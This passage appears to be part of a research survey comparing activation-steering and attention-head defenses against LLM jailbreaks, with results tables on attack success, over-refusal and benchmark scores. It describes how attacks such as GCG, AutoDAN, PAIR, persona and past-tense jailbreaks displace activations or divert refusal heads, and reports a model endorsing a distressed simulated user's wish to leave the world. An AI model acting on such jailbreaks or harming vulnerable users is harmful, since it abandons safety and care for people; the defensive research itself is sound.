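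|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 24.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 25.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 25.5% | 23.3% |

The method roughly matched AlphaSteer on safety and did slightly better on over-refusal. On Mistral, it did so without being fitted on any jailbreaks, while AlphaSteer had been fitted on all six families. This is good evidence that the simulated activations resemble real ones closely enough to be useful. An ablation on Llama also supports this. When Chen and colleagues stopped searching for directions that were hard to correct, the simulated activations overlapped less with real jailbreaks, and the defense improved more slowly and ended up worse. The researchers caution that this overlap helps interpret the results but does not prove causation.

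The weak point is over-refusal, which more than doubled on Llama and rose from 1.7% to 20.7% on Mistral. It rose even though the training data included harmless prompts from the same benchmark, so the flat region around harmless prompts evidently does not extend as far as intended. AlphaSteer's XSTest scores were nearly unchanged, but it wrongly refused about a quarter of these harder prompts. Ability suffered less, and the largest drop in GSM8K accuracy was four points, on Qwen.

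More flexible steering is not always better. When Sheng and colleagues replaced AlphaSteer's linear regression with a two-layer network on Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused slightly more jailbreaks, but the share of XSTest prompts it answered fell from 91.2% to 63.6%. They suspect that the network overfitted.

### TERM: steering without a refusal target

All these methods need examples of refusal to determine which direction to push the activations, but Dang and colleagues' TERM does not. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and continuously adjusts how much it damps a layer's own update to the residual stream. If a layer would add u to the activation x, damping replaces x + u with x + (1 − δ)u, where δ is between 0 and 1. TERM doesn't estimate a refusal vector, so errors in that vector cannot weaken the defense. But the edit also doesn't push the activation toward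 refusal, so TERM relies on the model's existing safety training to produce one. It could therefore work less well on models that have hardly learned to refuse.

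## Moving jailbroken activations back toward normal ones

Most of the defenses described so far assume that a jailbreak weakens the model's refusal, so they strengthen it. Other methods assume that a jailbreak moves the model's activations out of the region where safety training is effective. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in their usual form, which produce activations in that region. These methods therefore move the activations back so that the model's own safety training leads it to refuse. If this is right, harmless prompts should need little or no correction, because their activations have not been displaced.

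### Do jailbroken activations lie outside the normal region?

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for this displacement in Vicuna-7B using 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 plain harmful ones and about 4,000 jailbroken ones from seven kinds of attack. At each layer, they drew a ball around the activations of the plain harmful prompts, large enough to hold 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of the jailbroken activations fell inside it. The displacement was largest in the early and middle layers.

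Gao and colleagues also took plain harmful prompts and pushed their activations a distance r in a random direction. The model refused over 99% of these prompts at r = 0 and fewer as r grew. Refusals fell most steeply over a narrow range of r, roughly 10 to 20 at the first layer. They interpret this steep fall as the edge, or "safety boundary", of the region where safety training works. But they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some of the fall may reflect garbled text rather than compliance.

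Other evidence indicates that jailbroken activations are distinctive. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, trained linear classifiers on four chat models to distinguish GCG prompts, plain harmful prompts and harmless prompts. Accuracy stayed above 95% from about the tenth layer onward. Derya and Sunar measured how closely activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, and found that jailbroken prompts occupy a different region from both harmless and plain harmful prompts.

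This shows that jailbroken activations are unusual, but not that this is why the jailbreaks work. Gao et al. and Wu et al. both took their harmless prompts from Alpaca's everyday instructions, and a long role-play template or a string of gibberish would make almost any request look different from those. A better control would put harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks. Such prompts misled the detectors that Bosco and Srinivasan trained only on plain prompts.

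### Compressing the outlying coordinates

Gao and colleagues' method, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), moves coordinates with extreme values back toward a center. To find that center, the researchers run 400 plain harmful requests through the model and compute the mean value μ of the coordinates at each layer. "Normal" here means normal for a harmful request that the model refuses. The values at each layer roughly follow a bell curve, so those far from μ are rare. In the published formula, μ depends only on the layer, so all coordinates in a layer have the same center.

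Each coordinate x that the defense edits then becomes

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so x′ can never be further than α from the mean. The other parameter, β, determines how soon the curve starts to flatten. For small deviations tanh(u) ≈ u, which gives

x′ − μ ≈ αβ(x − μ)

Values near the mean therefore stay the same only if αβ is about 1. The table shows three coordinates with an invented mean of 0.1.

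| x before | x′ with α = 2, β = 0.5 | x′ with α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.200 |
| 1.1 | 1.024 | 0.562 |
| 6.1 | 2.090 | 1.095 |

In the middle column, where αβ = 1, the penalty leaves 0.3 almost unchanged and cuts 6.1 to about 2.1. In the last column, where αβ = 0.5, even the value close to the mean moves halfway to it. Gao and colleagues describe their penalty as leaving ordinary values alone, but they started their parameter search from α = 1 and β = 0.5 and do not report the final values.

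That search also chose the layers and the share of coordinates to edit. It maximized

0.8 × (share of GCG prompts refused) + 0.2 × (share of layers left unedited)

This score does not measure the effect on harmless prompts. The search mostly chose early and middle layers, including layers 5 and 12 of 32 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B. The researchers say this supports their account of where jailbreaks act. However, the search began with layers 2 and 12 switched on, so its choices are not fully independent evidence.

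The next table shows the share of harmful requests that Vicuna-7B refused, out of all 520 in the public test set AdvBench. AutoDAN is an attack that evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm.

| Attack | No defense | ABD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| GCG, a new suffix for each request | 5.3% | 98.2% |
| PAIR | 28.2% | 91.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 20.8% |

With three more attacks included, the average is 86.5%, although the paper's abstract claims over 98%. ABD did best against GCG, the attack used to tune it. It added less than 1% to the running time, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to ordinary instructions about as highly as before (3.33 out of 5, compared with 3.28). The study did not test harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

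Gao and colleagues report that, after the edit, all the jailbroken activations lay inside the ball around the harmful prompts, yet the model still failed to refuse nearly four-fifths of the AutoDAN prompts. Being inside the ball is evidently not enough to make the model refuse. The ball may also be a poor guide to the region that matters for refusal, since compressing coordinates toward a common center could bring harmless activations inside it too. The paper doesn't report how many harmless activations end up there.

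### Reversing the shift that jailbreaks cause

A more direct approach is to measure the displacement and subtract it. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran 282 harmful requests through each model with and without a given jailbreak. They averaged the difference at the last token of the instruction:

v = mean(jailbroken − plain)

During generation, they subtracted this jailbreak vector at one middle layer and every token position:

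h ← h − v

This moves the average activation for that jailbreak back onto the average for the plain harmful requests.

A vector made from one type of jailbreak also worked against others. Even the vector computed from GCG's gibberish suffixes stopped handwritten templates. The researchers tested each vector on jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without a defense is 100%. The table shows the average rates after subtraction. The middle column uses the same vectors without their component along a harmfulness direction, computed from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them.

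| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT-7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The random vectors stopped 29% to 43% of the attacks, sometimes because the answers no longer addressed the question, so some of the effect is just disruption. The jailbreak vectors did far better, and on three of the four models much of their advantage depended on the harmfulness component. Subtracting a jailbreak vector thus largely restores the model's recognition of harm, which makes it more like adding a harmfulness or refusal direction than the premise suggests. But the jailbreaks that suppressed this recognition most were not the ones that succeeded most often, so something else must also be involved, especially on MPT-7B.

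The edit is also a form of always-on steering, so harmless prompts get the same push even though no jailbreak has moved their activations. MMLU accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna models and MPT-7B, by up to 5 on three Llama models, and by 16 on Qwen, where the defense had looked nearly perfect. Ball and colleagues leave tuning and further benchmarks to future work. Assogba and colleagues built their dense baseline in much the same way, and it did not make Llama-3.1-8B safer without unacceptable side effects.

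JBShield corrects activations along two separate directions, and only when a detector flags a jailbreak. As Derya and Sunar describe it, the method extracts both directions from matrices of paired differences. The toxic direction comes from harmful minus harmless prompts, and the jailbreak direction from jailbroken minus plain harmful ones. Each is the top singular vector of its matrix, the single direction that accounts for most of the differences. JBShield classes a prompt as a jailbreak only if both concepts are strongly present. Its mitigation component, JBShield-M, then adds the toxic concept and subtracts the jailbreak concept, so that the model again represents the prompt as harmful and the jailbreak has less influence.

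The jailbreak direction and the layer where JBShield reads it are specific to one family of attacks, so the defender has to know which kind of attack to expect. Derya and Sunar also broke the defense with suffixes optimized against it (see the section on attackers who know the defense).

SafeInt learns the correction instead of using a fixed direction. At layer 12, it changes the activation of the last prompt token to

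h̃ = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh)

The rows of U are a small number of perpendicular directions of length 1, so Uh gives the activation's position along them. Since UUᵀ is the identity matrix, multiplying the equation by U gives

Uh̃ = Wh + b

The edit changes only the activation's components along those few directions, replacing them with new values computed from the prompt. The size and direction of the change can therefore vary between prompts, as in adaptive steering.

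Training sets U, W and b using three losses:

- A classification loss rewards edits after which classifiers at later layers label jailbroken prompts as plain harmful ones.
- A contrastive loss pulls jailbroken activations toward those of plain harmful prompts and away from both harmless prompts and their own original positions.
- A reconstruction loss penalizes any movement of harmless or plain harmful prompts.

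The reconstruction loss builds the premise of this family of methods into training by penalizing changes to activations that have not been displaced. It can do this only for the kinds of harmless prompts in the training data, which again came from Alpaca.

Wu and colleagues trained SafeInt only on GCG prompts and tested it on 50 AdvBench requests per attack, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate fell from 90% to zero for GCG, from 82% to 2% for AutoDAN, from 54% to 2% for PAIR and from 30% to 4% for requests translated into other languages. This is good evidence that different attacks displace activations in similar ways. However, SafeInt often beat the best rival defense by only a small margin, and a single request changes the success rate by two percentage points. SafeDecoding, a defense that reweights the model's choice of words, let through 4% of the PAIR prompts,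 which is one prompt more than SafeInt. On Llama-2-7B, SafeInt reduced the success rate of all six attacks to zero, but three of them had succeeded no more than 2% of the time without a defense.

The researchers report that usefulness was largely unchanged on two general benchmarks, MT-Bench and Just-Eval. Neither is designed to measure over-refusal.

### Capping drift from the usual persona

"Normal" can also refer to a chat model's usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost. They subtracted the average activation during full role play from the average during ordinary answers. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model is to its default persona as a helpful assistant.

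Their defense, activation capping, sets a minimum on the activation's component along this axis:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum for v·h, the activation's component along that axis. Suppose τ = 5. If v·h is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0 and the activation doesn't change. If v·h is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the edit adds 3v and raises the component to exactly 5.

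Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are considerably larger than those in most steering studies. They tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply. Without steering, the models in the study gave harmful answers to such prompts 65% to 89% of the time. Capping lowered the rate by nearly 60% in relative terms, so a quarter to a third of the attempts probably still succeeded. In one published conversation, Qwen kept the role of an information broker but either refused requests about insider trading or suggested legal alternatives.

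Total performance did not fall across four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. This is more informative than a benchmark on which the steering never activates, because many of the model's ordinary answers probably received a small push. The researchers set τ close to the average for those answers, so many probably fell below it. However, they picked the best of many settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

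Distance from the default Assistant persona only roughly predicts harmful answers. In a separate experiment, Qwen received a role and an unrelated question in one message, then a harmful request in the next. It complied with the harmful request more often when its first answer was further from the Assistant persona, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that persona, but harmful answers were more common after "demon".

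Models can also drift during harmless conversations. They moved well away from the default when simulated users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Drift in emotional conversations can be dangerous. Llama's last reply in one endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped model identified signs of serious distress. But the cap would also restrain a model when a user asks it to write as a bitter old sailor. None of the four tests measures fiction or role play, so how much the cap harms responses to such requests is unknown.

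### Anchoring a prompt to safe versions of itself

If the normal activation depends on the subject and style of the prompt, a single reference for all prompts will be wrong for unusual ones. *NeuroArmor*, by Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), builds a new reference for each prompt. It creates three safe variants that keep the topic but ask for something harmless, such as an analysis of the risks or a lawful alternative. The model processes these variants, and the defense compares their activations with that of the original prompt.

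The comparison uses a safety direction v, the average shift from harmful prompts to their safe versions. A detector checks how far the prompt differs from its variants along v and how widely the activations are spread. It combines these measurements with rules that look for signs of disguise in the text. If it fires, the defense chooses between several edits. One of them pushes the activation along v and then blends it with the variants' average μ:

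h ← (1 − β)(h + α|h|v) + βμ

For single-turn prompts, β is between 0.20 and 0.52. Suppose β is 0.28 and, along one direction, the pushed activation is −2 and the safe variants average 3. The result is 0.72 × (−2) + 0.28 × 3 = −0.6, so the activation moves toward the safe variants but stays closer to its starting value.

The main test on Llama-3-8B used 2,416 jailbreaks and 2,925 harmless prompts, many from OR-Bench-Hard. The attack column counts any answer the defense did not block. When GPT-4 judged whether answers were actually harmful, the rate fell from 25.7% to 0.9%.

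| Defense | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 30.3% |
| Fixed safety vector | 23.9% | 33.5% |
| NeuroArmor | 1.6% | 22.1% |
| NeuroArmor, detector without safe variants | 30.3% | 34.3% |
| NeuroArmor, every prompt re-anchored | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The system stopped nearly all the attacks and reduced over-refusal, though it still refused 47.8% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, down from 65.4%. Generating an answer took about 20% longer than without a defense.

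It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from changing the activations. Only 18% of the test prompts had safe variants stored in advance. For the rest, the defense chose templates using a list of words including "malware", "bomb" and "base64", so a harmless question about removing malware would get variants written for a risky request. In multi-turn conversations, the defense rewrites the next answer as text. Lin and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully separated the effect of the safe variants from that of the templates and thresholds.

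They also made the edit at the model's final layer. The premise requires later layers to detect the harm once the activation is corrected, but here there are none, so the edit acts directly on the choice of the next word.

The last row of the table is the most direct test of what re-anchoring does to harmless prompts. The model refused every one of them, whereas an edit that only undid displacement should have changed little. The supposedly safe region was in practice a region where the model refuses, and harmless prompts got answers only because the detector kept most of them out of it.

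## Rescaling attention heads

The defenses described so far edit the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all the model's components. Others intervene earlier, in the attention heads that write to it. One reason to do so is that a suffix studied by Arditi and colleagues diverted the attention of heads that normally help write the refusal direction. If a jailbreak works through particular heads, a defender might correct only those heads.

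### What a head computes

For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the current token's query q with the key k_i of every token so far, converts the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the values v_i:

score_i = q·k_i / √d

a_i = exp(score_i) / Σ exp(score_j)

o = Σ a_i v_i

Here d is the length of the vectors. The weights a_i add up to 1, so more attention to one part of the prompt means less for the rest. A matrix W then turns the output o into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. A defense can change the weights to control where the head gets its information, or change the output to control how much the head contributes.

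### Which heads carry refusal

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score each head by how far its contribution at the last prompt token extends along the refusal direction r:

s = |Wo · r| / |r|

For each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, they ranked the heads by this score, switched off the highest-scoring ones and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. With 50 of its 1,024 heads switched off, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave detailed instructions for a poisoning that it had previously refused to discuss. The rankings were also fairly stable. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least four heads ranked near the top for every request.

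Because the score uses an absolute value, a head that writes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that writes strongly toward it, so a defender can't use the score alone to choose which heads to strengthen. Switching off heads also damages the model more generally. With around 200 heads off, the answers became very short or incoherent, and nearly half of Qwen-7B's answers began with a claim not to understand the question.

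Researchers also disagree about where these heads are. Huang and colleagues found them mostly in the middle and later layers, while Zhou and colleagues had earlier placed them mainly in the early layers. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement, since it ranks heads that write refusal directly higher than earlier heads that supply them with information.

Jailbreaks reduced the combined score of the top eight heads, but the effect on individual heads varied by attack. In Llama-2, one attack almost eliminated one important head's contribution and increased another's. A defense that restores a fixed set of heads may therefore work better against some attacks than others.

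Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request received during a GCG attack, relative to the same request on its own. In Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio across heads was about 0.8 with the initial suffix and about 0.3 after optimization. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length can't explain the fall. They found the same pattern with AutoDAN and with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

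### Redirecting attention to the request

Hu and colleagues' defense, Attention Sharpening, divides the attention scores of the prompt tokens by a temperature T below 1 before converting them into weights, which exaggerates the differences between tokens. It then rescales the weights so that the prompt as a whole receives as much attention as before. At T = 0.5, for example, this is equivalent to squaring each original weight and rescaling the results.

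Suppose the request has two tokens with attention weights of 0.2 each, and the jailbreak text has twelve with 0.05 each. Rescaling raises the request's share of the attention from 40% to 73%, because its attention is concentrated on fewer tokens. But if one jailbreak token has a weight of 0.4 and ten others have 0.02 each, rescaling lowers the request's share from 40% to 33%. Hu and colleagues argue that rescaling helps in this case too, because a model that loses track of the request can't answer it usefully. Some of the protection may therefore come from confusing the model instead of making it refuse.

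On jailbreaks that had already succeeded against each model, Attention Sharpening reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 75% on Mistral-7B, 53% on Qwen2.5-7B, 47% on Llama-3.1-8B and 28% on Gemma-2-9B. The average win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. Token Highlighter, an existing defense that weakens influential prompt tokens, did slightly better on both measures on average, but it needs a gradient computation for each prompt, while Attention Sharpening adds negligible computation.

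Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, redirect attention more deliberately. They first separate each jailbreak into the core request P and the surrounding attack text T, and compare the average attention per token that a head gives to each:

S = (A(P) − A(T)) / A(P)

If a head gives request tokens an average of 0.02 and attack tokens 0.03, S is −0.5. They average S over jailbreaks that the model resisted and over jailbreaks that succeeded, and subtract the second average from the first. A large positive difference marks a head that attends relatively more to the request when the model resists. These are the heads that DETAM edits. (One passage in the paper reverses the sign of the selection rule, but the analysis and the explanation both support this version.)

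When a new prompt arrives, a language model picks out the core request. For about the first five tokens of the answer, DETAM then boosts attention to that request in the selected heads by a factor β of 5. The paper describes multiplying entries of the attention mask by β, which would normally do nothing, because the mask entries for visible tokens are zero. The intended effect is presumably to multiply the weights and rescale them. A request with 40% of a head's attention would then get

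5 × 0.4 / (5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 77%

Across five attacks on 100 requests, DETAM reduced the average attack success rate, as judged by a language model, from 31.8% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 61.6% to 2.2% on Vicuna-13B. Its effect on over-refusal depends on the prompts. DETAM raised Llama-2's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 32.0% to 66.4%, although the two rival defenses in the same test did worse, at about 78%. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals fell from 92.3% to 85.7%.

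The choice of heads matters less than DETAM's design implies. On Llama-3-8B, a random-search attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defense, 22% with DETAM applied to random heads and 4% with it applied to heads selected on Llama-2. Redirecting attention in random heads therefore gave most of the improvement. The improvement also depended on correctly identifying the request within the prompt. A defender who can do that could instead submit the request alone and see whether the model refuses, but the main comparison does not include this simpler option.

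### ASGuard: repairing one known weakness

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) look for attention heads that help a jailbreak succeed. Their main target is the past-tense jailbreak, in which a user asks how people did something harmful instead of how to do it. For each model, they collected one group of requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and another that it refused in both.

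They then traced which connections between model components mattered most in each group. Their method gradually changes the activations from those for the present-tense prompt to those for the past-tense one, and multiplies each connection's change by its average effect on the output. They kept the attention heads that appeared among the most important connections only when the jailbreak succeeded. Setting these heads to zero cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 42% to 29%, while setting random heads to zero changed it by only one or two percentage points. One of the selected heads distinguished past from present tense with 77% accuracy.

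Instead of removing these heads, ASGuard learns a vector of multipliers c for each one, with a separate multiplier for every coordinate of its output:

o ← c ⊙ o

The multipliers are trained to make the model more likely to refuse the jailbroken requests. They are the same for every prompt, so the defender can build them into W without adding computation at run time. Park and colleagues then fine-tune the whole model to refuse while the multipliers are active, and remove them afterward. This is meant to teach the model a way of refusing that does not depend on the weak heads. The finished defense is therefore a fine-tuned model, and only the intermediate version edits activations at run time.

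| Model and version | Past-tense attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2% |
| Multipliers only | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Full ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 51% | 12.9% | 74.2% |
| Multipliers only | 37% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Full ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 38% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Multipliers only | 26% | 72.4% | 50.3% |
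| Full ASGuard | 19% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, none | 28% | 43.5% | 60.5% |
| Multipliers only | 17% | 48.8% | 59.5% |
| Full ASGuard | 9% | 69.2% | 60.6% |

Fine-tuning recovered the lost MMLU accuracy but made over-refusal worse on every model, especially Qwen. The repair more than doubled false refusals on Llama, so its effects are not confined to past-tense prompts, although Park and colleagues call it surgical and say that it minimizes over-refusal. Some of the fine-tuning methods they compared it with did refuse even more harmless prompts. GCG's success rate on the same Llama model also fell from 15% to 1%, which fits a general increase in refusal.

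### AttentionSwitch: a multiplier for each head and token

ASGuard first chooses the heads and then learns fixed multipliers for them. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, learn both together, and their multipliers depend on the prompt. For each selected head and each prompt token, the method computes one positive number α from the head's query:

α = exp(λ tanh(q̃·w/√d + b))

o ← αo

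Here q̃ is the query rescaled to a standard size, and w and b are learned separately for each head. With λ = log 5, α lies between 1/5 and 5. If the expression inside tanh is 0, α is 1 and the head is unchanged. α is about 2.1 when the expression is 0.5 and about 0.48 when it is −0.5.

A single multiplier α keeps the direction of the head's output. With α = 2, an output of (3, 4) becomes (6, 8), whereas separate multipliers of 2 and 0.5 for the two components would produce (6, 2). Obidov and colleagues found that separate multipliers stopped about as many attacks as a single one but led to slightly more refusals of harmless prompts.

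The direction of the residual stream does change, though, because the heads now contribute in different proportions. At each layer, the method directly adds

Σ (α_h − 1)W_h o_h

to the residual stream, where the sum runs over the selected heads h. AttentionSwitch is thus a form of adaptive steering whose vector is a mixture of what the heads already write. This also limits it. If a jailbreak has reduced a head's contribution to zero, no multiplier can bring it back. The method would have to strengthen other heads or weaken those that favor compliance.

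Training leaves the model's weights alone and proceeds in three stages:

1. Learn w and b with every head active.
2. Give each head a selection score, and add random noise to the scores so that training tries different combinations. Scale only the K heads with the highest totals, and adjust the scores along with w and b.
3. Remove the noise, fix the K best heads and continue training w and b for those alone.

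Picking the top K heads is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient. The second stage therefore runs the model with the heads actually picked, but uses a smooth approximation of the choice to decide how to adjust the scores. In every stage, training makes a refusal more likely after harmful prompts and the model's original answer more likely after harmless ones. The method scales 20% of the heads by default, which in Llama-3.1-8B is about 205 heads and 26,000 learned numbers.

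The defense applies the multipliers only while the model processes the prompt. Each layer caches the keys and values of the prompt tokens so that the model can reuse them for each new word. Rescaling a head changes the residual stream, which changes the keys and values that later layers cache. The model produces the first word of its answer from the edited residual stream and attends to the edited cache while writing the rest. Generation took 202 milliseconds per prompt on average, compared with 197 for the undefended models. The paper does not test whether the effect weakens over long answers, in which a growing share of the context is text that the defense has not edited.

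### AttentionSwitch compared with ASGuard

Obidov and colleagues trained both defenses on 30 or 120 samples, half of them harmless. The harmful samples were plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG prompts. The test used 2,115 new harmful prompts, divided equally among these three kinds and six others. The table shows the share of test prompts that each model rejected, as judged by WildGuard.

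| Model | No defense | ASGuard, 30 samples | ASGuard, 120 samples | AttentionSwitch, 30 samples | AttentionSwitch, 120 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.7% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 92.1% | 98.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 43.2% | 75.1% | 97.6% | 91.6% | 97.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.8% | 78.4% | 80.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.8% | 91.8% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

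ASGuard matched AttentionSwitch only on OpenChat with 120 samples, and in that test the model gave helpful answers to 70.8% of ordinary instructions, compared with 97.0% under AttentionSwitch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ASGuard because its developers designed it to repair one known weakness, not to stop nine kinds of prompt at once. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same samples often stopped as many attacks as AttentionSwitch but usually made the models much less helpful.

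Six of the nine kinds of test prompt came from gradient-based attacks, so the averages are a relatively weak measure of performance against fluent jailbreaks. With 30 samples, AttentionSwitch rejected only 74.0% of the handwritten jailbreaks on OpenChat and 72.8% on DeepSeek, but with 120 samples it rejected 94.5% and 98.7%.

AttentionSwitch did not need jailbreak examples. When Obidov and colleagues used 15 plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, the models still rejected 96.4% of the test prompts on average, almost the same as with the mixed set. AttentionSwitch evidently learns to strengthen a general response to harmful content, whereas ASGuard identifies the heads involved in a particular jailbreak technique.

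The method also increased false refusals. The next table shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the models refused.

| Model | No defense | AttentionSwitch, 30 samples | AttentionSwitch, 120 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.0% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 4.0% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 10.8% | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

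With 30 samples, Llama refused 14 more times out of 250. Over-refusal was higher with 120 samples than with 30 on all five models, even though half the added samples were harmless. The defense lowered the share of ordinary instructions the models answered by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. MMLU scores hardly changed, except for Vicuna's, which fell by 1.6 points.

### What makes it work, and how many heads it needs

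The paper presents joint learning as its main advance, but making the multipliers depend on the prompt contributes more. These are averages over the five models with 30 samples:

| Version | Attacks rejected | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|
| Joint selection, prompt-dependent multipliers | 96.6% | 10.1% |
| Heads selected first, prompt-dependent multipliers | 92.7% | 14.4% |
| Joint selection, fixed multipliers | 82.9% | 11.4% |
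| Heads selected first, fixed multipliers | 80.8% | 11.0% |

Using fixed multipliers reduces protection by about 14 points, while selecting the heads beforehand reduces it by about four. Joint selection is fairly consistent, with 71% to 79% of the selected heads the same from one training run to another, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The method protected models best when it scaled 20% to 30% of the heads. With 30 samples, the models rejected 77.6% of attacks when the method scaled 1% of the heads, 96.6% at 20%, 95.4% at 50% and 92.3% at 100%. Across these settings, they answered about 97% to 99% of ordinary instructions.

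Obidov and colleagues do not explain this peak. At the low end, the method probably can't reach enough of the relevant heads, since one percent of Llama's heads is only about ten and the method can multiply each head's output by at most 5. At the high end, overfitting is a plausible cause. Scaling every head in Llama means learning about 132,000 numbers from 30 samples, and some of the multipliers will probably fit accidents of those samples. More data should reduce overfitting, and the drop from the peak to scaling all heads does shrink, from 4.3 points with 30 samples to 2.9 with 60 and 2.6 with 120. The peak is broad and results varied considerably between models, so 20% is a reasonable default but not a precise optimum.

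### Does this leave safety concentrated in a few heads?

Huang and colleagues regard the concentration of refusal in a few heads as the underlying weakness, because an attacker has to disrupt only those heads. Strengthening them would not remove this weakness. The objection applies most clearly to a method that restores a handful of refusal heads. AttentionSwitch edits a fifth of the heads and can weaken some while strengthening others, but it still depends on whatever safety behavior the model has already learned.

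Huang and colleagues instead train the model to spread refusal across more heads. Their method, Attention Head-level Dropout, fine-tunes the model on refusals of 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half the heads. Since any head may be off, the model has to learn several redundant ways to refuse. On ordinary instructions, all heads stay on, and training keeps the model close to its original answers.

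After this training, switching off the highest-scoring heads increased harmful answers much more gradually. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. Against one version of AutoDAN, the share of harmful answers fell from 71% to zero on Llama-2. It fell from 100% to 1.3% on Llama-3, to 2% on Qwen and to 21% on Qwen2. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard changed by at most about 2.5 points, and most ability scores changed by less than two points.

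However, fine-tuning on refusals can increase resistance by itself, and the main results compare the trained models only with the originals, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from spreading refusal across heads. The full version of ASGuard also fine-tunes a model while part of it is impaired. When Park and colleagues traced the connections again afterwards, only one of the eleven heads they had originally linked to the past-tense jailbreak in Llama still appeared.

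## Reading internal signals while the answer is being written

AttentionSwitch finishes its edits before the model starts its answer, and conditional steering has also been turned on or off by then. Both can fail if nothing in the prompt reveals the attack. An answer is harder to disguise, because useful instructions for something harmful must eventually state the harmful steps.

In a cipher attack, for example, the user encodes the request so the prompt doesn't look harmful, but the model has to work out its meaning to answer. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tracked activations under a range of jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, these often overlapped with activations from harmless prompts. As the model wrote its answer, they drifted toward the region of plain harmful requests. The drift began almost at once on Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

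### SafeDecoding: changing the first two tokens

The approach goes back to *SafeDecoding*, a defense that Xu, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. They noticed that even when a GCG suffix made "Sure" by far the most likely first word, the top candidates still included words that begin a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry".

To promote those words, they first train a safer copy of the model, called the expert. The model answers 36 harmful questions, GPT-4 picks out the refusals, and the researchers fine-tune the copy on at most 72 of them, which takes less than a minute. For the first two tokens of each answer, the defense then combines the original model's probability p for each candidate x with the expert's probability p′:

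P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

The default α is 3. The rule considers only candidates that rank highly in both models, going down the two rankings until they share at least five tokens, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is a case with invented probabilities:

| First token | Original model | Expert | Combined, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "I", as in "I cannot" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
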